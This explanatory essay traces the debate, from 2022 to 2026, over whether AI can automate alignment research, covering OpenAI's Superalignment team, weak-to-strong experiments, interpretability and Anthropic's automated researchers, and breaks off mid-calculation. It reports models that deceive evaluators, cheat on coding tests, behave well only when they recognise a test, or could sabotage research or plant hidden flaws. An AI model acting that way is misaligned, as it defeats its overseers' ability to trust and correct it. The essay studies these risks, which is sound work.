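# Whether AI can automate alignment research fast enough to keep pace with capabilities

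## 2022 to 2024: the proposal to automate alignment research, and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Several AI companies expect to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and they hope to make those systems safe by having AI do much of the safety research. An AI good enough to do that research could also help make AI more powerful, so the safety work has to come early enough, and be reliable enough, to keep pace with those advances. The dispute over whether it can took shape in 2022 around a proposal by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI.

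### Background

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Capabilities are what the system is able to do, whether or not it tends to do it. For example, the ability to write a computer virus is a capability, while whether a model writes one for any stranger who asks is a question of alignment. Alignment research is the search for methods that produce the intended behaviour, and for tests of whether those methods work. Capabilities research makes systems able to do more.

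The main alignment method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a language model's answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT, a model the company trained with RLHF, to an ordinary language model a hundred times its size.

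RLHF relies on the people comparing answers to tell good ones from bad ones. They can usually do this for a short reply to a customer, but often cannot for a large body of computer code or a scientific paper with a subtle mistake. In those cases, the training rewards whatever looks right. OpenAI acknowledged that a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. The problem gets worse as models improve, and it may become severe for AI much smarter than any person.

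Scalable oversight refers to attempts to close this gap, usually by giving the human judge an AI assistant. In the simplest version, a critic model reads code and points to a suspected bug, and the person only has to decide whether the bug is real. When OpenAI tried this on summaries of text, people with access to AI critiques found 50% more flaws on average. In a more ambitious version, recursive reward modelling, the assisted person trains a better assistant, which helps to judge harder work, and the process repeats.

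Some research tasks need this help much more than others. A score can determine success on a measurable task, such as raising the share of planted bugs that a critic catches. A fuzzy task has no clear criterion for success. Examples include choosing which of five research directions deserves the next year and judging whether an experiment on today's models is informative about far more capable ones. Fuzzy tasks become hard to supervise when people make systematic errors in judging them, because asking more people does not remove a mistake they share. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* draws a similar line. It expresses the most optimism about research that experiments or formal methods can check, and the hope of using that research to automate the remaining conceptual work.

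### Leike's proposal

Leike thought people might never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, and might not have to. He proposed building an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product, a term from software start-ups), an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It would help align its successor, which would help align the one after that.

The argument begins with a shortage of people, since Leike's team had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them. Good researchers take years to train, but software can be copied instantly. If an AI can do the work, a company can make more progress on alignment by buying compute (processing power) to run more copies. The copies need not be brilliant on average. Leike asked what the best of a hundred machine-generated alignment ideas would look like, and then the best of a million. Generating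 many ideas helps only if someone can recognise the best one, so the proposal also assumes that evaluating an idea is easier than producing one. Researchers could then spend their time reviewing the AI's ideas.

Finally, the system only has to match good human researchers in the relevant fields. Leike pointed out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that such a system would not need an internet connection, persistent memory or goals of its own. It would not have to compete in a market either, so its developer could accept a safer design that ran slower or cost more.

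In July 2023 Leike told Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, to make research a hundred or a thousand times faster. If people keep a fraction *h* of the work and machines do the rest instantly, total output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If AI took over every measurable task but left people a tenth of the work, all of it fuzzy, research could go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines were.

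Leike conceded from the start that the proposal had a serious drawback. A system very close in design to an alignment MVP might accelerate AI progress in general more than alignment, because most of the daily work in empirical alignment research is ordinary machine-learning work: writing code, running experiments and reading the results. In 2022 he answered that machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway, limited mainly by the models' ability, so an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace. He told Filan that an alignment team's particular job was to automate the part nobody else would, which was working on the vague questions about what to try next. He also argued that alignment would gain more from automation because its research community was so much smaller.

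That last argument depends on how the gains from AI are distributed. If a company has 20 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and gives each group 10,000 AI workers of equal skill, the ratio between the two efforts goes from 1:50 to nearly 1:1. If AI instead makes every existing researcher ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 1:50. The difference between the two cases is who gets the chips, which the company's management decides. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique from the time, drew the related conclusion that Leike must be assuming either that alignment reduces performance very little or that OpenAI would have a large lead over its rivals and the discipline to hold back until it had an adequate method.

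### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Leike supports this premise with examples from several fields. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Spectators can follow a chess match that they could never play, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. The example closest to research is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By Leike's estimate, a paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

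That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual share, would already agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers who share a blind spot can also agree and still be wrong. Leike acknowledged other gaps. Checking a signature is harder than writing one, and encryption relies on some things being easy to make but very hard to recognise. He worried most about work that an AI had designed to mislead. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by manipulating only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know the technique would approve the code.

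Critics thought this exception was so broad that it defeated the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, he claimed that no AI output that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raised a related objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (March 2023). He began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth argued that a client who does not understand the field asks for the wrong thing, cannot tell an expert from a confident fraud, and does not notice when the job has gone wrong. The last problem is the most serious for Leike's plan, which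 relies on trial and error and therefore needs someone to notice the errors. Wentworth advised people who hope to delegate alignment to become much better at it themselves first.

Other critics made the same point with a counting argument. Suppose that 2^200 possible documents would strike a reviewer as a promising alignment plan, and that 2^100 of those would actually work. A system that picks at random among the impressive plans has one chance in 2^100 of finding one that works, and selecting further for impressiveness does not help. The numbers are invented, and defenders of delegation reasonably replied that the same argument would rule out plans written by humans, and that it ignores the reviewer's skill and the length of the review. Still, the argument illustrates the critics' fear that a system would optimise against its reviewers. A system that has learned to win approval may make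 exactly the mistakes its reviewers miss, whereas the mistakes in a human colleague's bad plan are usually honest.

Leike replied that unaided people probably can't reliably reject bad alignment proposals. He was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them. He added that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, human researchers are in trouble too, since they could never convince anyone to adopt a correct solution. That is true, but it doesn't show that delegating alignment research to AI would work, and it may just mean that the situation is bad either way.

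Filan pressed Leike on the weaker version of the concern. People who prefer good-sounding criticism might train a critic to produce it, use that critic to train the next, and end up with a chain of assistants that are excellent at sounding right. Leike called the concern valid and important, and proposed two ways to measure it. Researchers can insert a subtle flaw into a sound piece of work and count how often an assisted reviewer finds it. They can also train a model to tell flawed versions from sound ones, then compare its accuracy with how often the same model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. A large difference would mean that the model can detect problems it does not report. Neither test requires an expert to know the right answer to an open question. But both cover only flaws that a person or model thought to insert, and Wentworth's ignorant client has trouble with the flaws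 that nobody has thought of.

### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI adopted the plan as a company project. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years, by July 2027. The team planned to "build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

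The announcement gave three steps for aligning this first researcher:

1. Train it, using AI assistance to judge work that people find hard to evaluate, and studying how its behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. Validate it, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. The study of those workings is known as interpretability.
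3. Stress-test the whole process, by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the methods catch them.

OpenAI also promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Filan that "to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 plus everything it had on order. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount, which would fall to 4% of the total if OpenAI's supply grew fivefold. Even so, Leike thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment put together.

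Leike's tight timetable required the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026. That would leave a year for the system to work on aligning superintelligence. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. A play-money prediction market gave a 15% chance of success within the four years, which is a harder target than eventual success. The team had also tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research and had found it not very useful.

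Reactions outside the company were mixed. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* praised the commitment as serious but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, arguing that it did not make the hard parts of the problem any easier. Filan raised a similar objection with Leike. An AI able to do creative research on misalignment would need to plan, think of things its developers had not, and understand deception very well. He suggested that anyone who could safely build such an AI might have few alignment problems left to give it. OpenAI had listed the same worry among the limitations of its approach in 2022. Leike proposed breaking research into small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a given paper, so that no single system had to pursue a long-term goal. He granted that whether useful skills would appear before dangerous ones was an empirical question.

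### The weak-to-strong experiments

In December 2023, the team published its best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People supervising superhuman AI will be weak supervisors of a strong system. No superhuman AI was available to practise on, so the team used a small language model in place of the human supervisors.

They began by training the small model on correct answers to a task, which made it a mediocre teacher. The teacher then labelled fresh examples, mistakes included, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, the researchers trained the same large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with proper teaching. They called that result the strong ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

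PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. The student might do better than copy its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text, so the teacher's labels may only need to indicate which task to do.

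Students beat their teachers in almost every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, but training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, improved the results. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, PGR was only about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2.

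The chatbot task most closely resembles alignment practice, because RLHF depends on a reward model that makes the same prediction. The researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and that none of their improvements worked in every setting. Students also learned their teachers' errors. When a student was much larger than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the faulty labels more closely. Later studies found related limits. In a version of the experiment with images, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses mathematical bounds to trace the main limits to the quality of the teacher and the training objective.

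PGR made part of a fuzzy problem measurable, which is a real achievement, but computing the ceiling requires correct answers, and there are none for work beyond human judgment. Burns and colleagues also warned that their setup might be too easy. Their large models had been trained on plenty of human-level text, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. Future models may also imitate human errors much more easily than these students imitated a small model's. Leike has since made a broader version of this point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, arguing that alignment is still "on easy mode" while models are not really superhuman.

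### The end of the team

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his public statement. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute and that its research was becoming harder and harder to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

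A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never kept its pledge. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team had never received close to 20% and that management had repeatedly refused its requests for more compute. Most of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. One said the problem had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike, wrote that safety work had to improve to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development.

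It is harder to tell whether OpenAI strictly broke its pledge, because the pledge was so vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until a large final instalment. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team little compute in the first year without breaking the pledge. The announcement had also promised the compute to the problem, not specifically to the team, and expected several teams to contribute. None of this explains why OpenAI turned down the team's requests when it had called the team its chief research bet and had given it far less than any plausible share.

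The episode is fairly damaging to Leike's argument on the question of resources. His claim that alignment could outpace capabilities assumed that somebody would put the machines to work on alignment, but the first company to promise this abandoned the promise within a year as products competed for the same resources. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether automating alignment research is feasible. The team lasted ten months of a planned forty-eight and ended a year before Leike had expected even to know which techniques to use. It never built an automated alignment researcher to test, and the first experiments with such systems came in 2026. Its only evidence on feasibility is GPT-4's poor performance as a research assistant and the uneven weak-to-strong results, both from models that are now several generations old.

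Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees, and continued the project there. A copy of his homepage on Longterm Wiki lists him as the leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

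## 2025: whether interpretability and delegated research could arrive in time

Two essays published in April 2025 focused on timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted researchers to be able to see inside AI systems before those systems became extremely powerful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asked whether AI could take over alignment research soon enough to keep pace with its own effect on capabilities. The two concerns are linked because a company that delegates alignment research to an AI needs to know whether the AI is doing the work honestly, and interpretability might provide the evidence.

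### What researchers could see inside a model

Developers choose a language model's design, data and training method rather than programming its behaviour directly. Training produces billions of numbers, and nobody knows what each one does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also wanted evidence from the model's internal workings.

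A model computes with units called neurons, whose activity depends on the model's input. Researchers had found neurons in image models that each stood for one thing, such as a car or a wheel, but most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The cause is superposition: a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

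To undo some of this mixing, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activity *x* at some point in the model as a weighted sum of patterns from a very long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many patterns at once, so the autoencoder learns to represent each moment of activity with a handful of patterns. These often correspond to ideas that a person can name. Anthropic calls the patterns features, and one of them represented "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see how it affects the model. When Anthropic strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

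Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million were at most 3% of the total. No team of people could read through 30 million features, so Anthropic had an AI interpret and label each one, an early and narrow case of AI doing alignment research.

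Features show which concepts are active, and circuits show how one leads to another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". By April 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions of them.

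He also described a blind test of whether any of this was useful. One group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result was encouraging, but the teams knew the model had a flaw, whereas auditors of a new model have to find out whether it has one.

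### Amodei's timetable

Amodei's long-term aim was an "MRI for AI", a scan likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix what they found, and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, which means they could arrive three to nine years before the scan was ready. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked.

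Anthropic set a nearer goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei urged other AI companies, universities and neuroscientists to put more work into the field. Anthropic would also try to use interpretability commercially, for instance in industries where customers need an explanation for each decision, and he encouraged competitors who didn't want it to gain that advantage to invest more too. He thought it was too early for governments to require scans, since nobody could yet specify what a law should demand. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

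Amodei's last proposal was to gain time by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which he believed could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without the restrictions, he expected both sides to reach powerful AI at about the same time, and he thought competition would then prevent any slowdown.

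By Amodei's own dates, the lead would be too short. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the leading developers waited two years, until 2029, that would still be a year before the earliest date he gave for the scanner. The proposal works only if the extra researchers speed up interpretability substantially, or if powerful AI arrives later than he feared. It also requires the leading developers to stop and wait, which Amodei discussed again in his 2026 essays.

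### Replies to Amodei

Some critics replied that interpretability was the wrong research to speed up. They thought it could help align only systems much like today's, while the companies were planning agents under far stronger pressure to achieve goals. Others found this claim too confident, and the critics gave little argument for it. Their stronger objection was that a company that understands its models better can also make them more capable, and Amodei had advertised interpretability as a commercial advantage. The critics were especially worried about models that might one day inspect and repair themselves. If developers trained such a model until its scans showed no problems, they might be teaching it to hide them.

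Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He agreed with advocates that a deceptive AI could fake good behaviour, but wrote that they held interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity with errors, and those errors could conceal something important. It is also very hard to prove that a model contains no deception, because even if researchers understand 99% of it, the deception may be in the remaining 1%. The field was nowhere near 99%. One researcher who replied to the post estimated that the best explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed.

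Nanda suggested, as a rough standard for high reliability, that a safeguard should have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubted that any current line of research would achieve this for superintelligence, and recommended combining several imperfect methods. Developers could have another AI read a model's written reasoning, question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt the model to misbehave. Interpretability would add a signal that makes different mistakes from the other methods. Nanda later acknowledged that he had at first set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, which Amodei had not made. They still disagreed about how much interpretability could achieve.

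Nanda made one large exception, for research done by AI. He did not feel he could predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" might discover ("mech interp" is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model from its parts). He thought that high reliability, if possible at all, would probably come from using AI short of superintelligence for research or monitoring. Amodei wanted dependable interpretability before the AI geniuses arrived, whereas Nanda suspected that it would take the geniuses to produce it. If so, people would have to trust these AIs with the research before they had dependable interpretability tools to check them.

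Two other critics, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), doubted the whole approach. Their article in the magazine AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compared an AI model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, they argued, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly all of it, including the rare cases where the danger often lies. They also listed findings that had not held up. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. A DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, and the team's explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and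 Hiscott preferred to study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, a method Hendrycks had worked on himself.

They argue more convincingly from interpretability's past disappointments than from the size of models. An explanation can reveal a dangerous tendency in a model without covering the whole model. It can also be too large for a person to grasp if an AI can read it, as Anthropic already assumed when labelling features. But people would then have to trust that AI, which brings back the problem of delegation.

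### Where the 2027 goal stood

Google DeepMind's experience supported much of the criticism. It had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Later that year, Robert Wiblin introduced an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda by reporting that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda said in the interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that read one property, such as whether a model is lying, from the model's internal activity. But he said he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models, which is where an automated researcher's overseers would need them.

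At the end of 2025, a Google DeepMind team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chose practical problems on which it could measure success. The team regretted having spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct network activity more accurately, because it could not say what a given improvement was worth. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on concrete tasks. For example, it had expected probes built from autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

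The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose usual alignment tests unexpectedly showed the rate of misaligned behaviour falling to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used two contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's activity that corresponded to suspecting a test, then subtracted that pattern while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this one pair of prompts.

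Researchers had used interpretability to make a safety test that no longer worked useful again, on a leading model, before its release. This is the best evidence that Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal, but it covers only part of that goal. The researchers had to know what they were looking for before they could construct the pattern. The method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of tests, and Google DeepMind warned that in such experiments it is hard to tell whether the tampering reveals a behaviour or causes it. Amodei had also put no numbers on "reliably" or "most", and nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so nobody can measure what share of them a method detects. With a year to go before 2027, researchers had good tools for particular problems but were still far from a scan that would find most of them.

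Automation had begun to help with the labour shortage. Researchers had made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out, which Google DeepMind counted among the field's real successes. Carlsmith discussed in his essay whether such agents could do the rest of alignment research.

### Carlsmith's case for automation

In a talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith reduced the problem to keeping a developer's capability frontier below its safety range all the way to superintelligence. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built, and the safety range is the most powerful AI it knows how to make safe.

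If AI workers made capabilities research ten times faster while people kept doing alignment research at the old pace, the frontier would advance by ten years' worth of work in the time the safety range advanced by one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith wrote that this looks "like a recipe for disaster" unless alignment needs only a little more work. The developer can hold back the frontier or expand the safety range faster. Carlsmith wanted both, but he was worried about the prospects for a long pause, which made automation more important.

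Carlsmith also argued that Leike's alignment MVP was the right goal. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align superintelligence alone, they could also do it with the help of AI as good as the best human experts, and probably faster. The argument is sound, but it does not show how much easier an MVP would be to build. He acknowledged that someone could think almost all the difficulty lies in safely automating top-level alignment research, much as Filan had suggested to Leike. Carlsmith disagreed because he expected superintelligence to pose further problems.

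### Which research can anyone check?

Carlsmith sorted research by how people judge it. He called the measurable tasks "number-go-up" work. In "normal science," people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts something new. Experiments and formal proofs can't settle conceptual research, so people can only think and argue about it. His main example was philosophy, where he considered humanity's record much weaker than in the sciences.

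Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from normal science by how ideas can be checked, whatever kind of thinking produced them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test it, so Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research. A good deal of alignment research is normal science in this sense, and in some ways it is easier than biology because researchers can copy a model, rerun it and change anything inside it. Other parts are conceptual. For example, a company deciding whether a new system is safe to build must combine many results into an argument about a question it cannot safely settle by trial and error.

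Carlsmith's hope of using testable research to automate the rest of alignment research depends on finding better ways to judge an argument. A person can judge a string theory textbook by reading it or by looking into the professors who wrote it. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on AI-assisted review, which is like reading the book. They could also study the behaviour and internal workings of the AI that produced an argument. One such experiment trains a model on the easiest physics problems, checks it on harder ones, and uses the result to estimate how far to trust it on even harder ones.

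Readers of the essay pointed to a weakness in that experiment. Up to a certain difficulty, answers that look right to people are mostly right. A model that has learned only to give answers that look right will pass every check in that range and fail beyond it, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Others thought Carlsmith underestimated how much unverifiable judgment goes into ordinary science. A scientist can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but may have no way to check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same difficulty would hold back automation in biology and capabilities research, so companies would have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

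### How the plan could fail

Poor evaluation could spoil the plan even if the AI meant no harm. Carlsmith treated scheming, in which an AI works against its developers to gain power, as a separate problem. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or withhold its best work, so developers would need much stricter checks. Carlsmith thought the first AIs able to do alignment research might well not be schemers, particularly if they arrived soon and resembled the models of 2025. If they were schemers, developers might detect this and train it away. As a last resort, developers might extract useful research from schemers under close guard, an idea that he said "should scare us". Doing so would be least dangerous for work whose quality people could verify without trusting the AI that produced it.

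The plan could also fail for lack of resources. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on, and someone has to do the tedious engineering needed to make AI good at it. A company might build an AI capable of alignment research but give it too little compute, or build it too late to use. Carlsmith called these failures extremely serious and said he had no sophisticated answer to them. It would be a mistake to treat them as minor after what happened to the Superalignment team.

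### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

Carlsmith took some comfort that capabilities researchers have trouble with evaluation too. Their models also cheat on coding tests and flatter users. If these faults slow the automation of alignment research, they should slow capabilities research as well.

The most serious objection in the essay's comments was that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort a company put into alignment. A company can judge its capabilities research by whether a model earns money and, later, by whether AI raises the world's output of chips and electricity, whereas the final judgment of alignment research comes from people, who may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also recover from almost any failure and try again, but a bad enough alignment failure could leave nobody able to do so.

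Another reader illustrated the point with an investor who gives an AI $100,000 and promises a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The investor waits a year before paying, in case fraud comes to light. With a bank statement, lawyers and enough time, the investor can judge the result without knowing how to judge a business plan. People could automate much of the economy this way without getting any better at evaluating research, which undermines Carlsmith's hope that commercial pressure would solve the evaluation problem for alignment as a by-product. Carlsmith partly answers this in his essay by arguing that rewards arriving after a year or more are too slow and scarce to be of much use for training. The reader was unconvinced, because people can pursue distant goals without having practised each one.

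The objection is strongest for conceptual research and for failures that appear only once an AI is powerful enough to act on them. It is much weaker for measurable alignment tasks, which can be scored as quickly as capabilities research. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate, and said he was very worried about the least cautious developers pushing ahead. He concluded that restraining capabilities would remain extremely important even if alignment research were successfully automated, and that norms and laws would probably have to play a large part in that restraint.

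## January to August 2026: the first experiments with automated alignment researchers

While at OpenAI, Leike wanted an automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote in a post titled *Alignment is not solved* that one was "in sight". His main reasons were that models had become better behaved during 2025 and were already doing much of his team's daily work.

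The improvement in behaviour had surprised Leike. Early in 2025, AI companies were relying much more on reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates. He became nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he later said "didn't age well".

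Leike measured the improvement with automated audits. An auditing model puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. A third model scores the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. A model can also score well because it recognises that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 often did. He thought this explained only a small part of the progress, at least at Anthropic. The company had found and removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the final model was less suspicious and better behaved.

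Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running routine experiments and reading most of the transcripts. Since early 2025 it had also been able to pass the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. However, according to a footnote in the post, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll around November 2025 that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 to 90 people with the tools can do the work of 100 without them, each person is about 11–33% more productive, which is useful but far below the hundredfold speed-up Leike had described in 2023.

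Leike admitted that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for a good part of 2025, and didn't really know why. He suggested making more of alignment measurable, for instance by writing a detailed marking scheme and revising it until it became hard to cheat. He also suggested that agents without a good researcher's taste, or sense of which ideas are worth trying, could try many more ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. He added that decisions requiring taste took up very little of his team's time. But running many more experiments could also require many more of those decisions.

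One reader replied that repeating an experiment helps only against independent mistakes. Rival groups of scientists catch each other's errors because they make different ones, but copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. The reader also argued that measurable work requires fuzzy judgment throughout, for example in choosing what to plot or which odd result to mention, so nobody can check that judgment separately.

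### The April experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic tried the approach on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that Leike's team at OpenAI had studied in 2023. It used the same score as that study, the performance gap recovered (PGR). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the work for general readers, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

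Both models came from the openly available Qwen family, and the student was eight times the size of the teacher. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. OpenAI's students had done poorly on this kind of task. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace but shared findings and code with the others. The agents could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR, but they never received the correct labels. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

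The researchers gave each agent only a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, but this made a large difference. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made them worse, because agents without one would first run a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea.

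One method they discovered, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. For each pair of answers, note how confident the teacher is, how much the strong model's opinion changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
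3. Use these clues to estimate how often the teacher is wrong about pairs like this one.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion, giving the teacher less weight where it seems unreliable.
5. Train the strong model on the combined judgments, use its improved opinions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeat.

The fourth step is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the probability that A is better becomes

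(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

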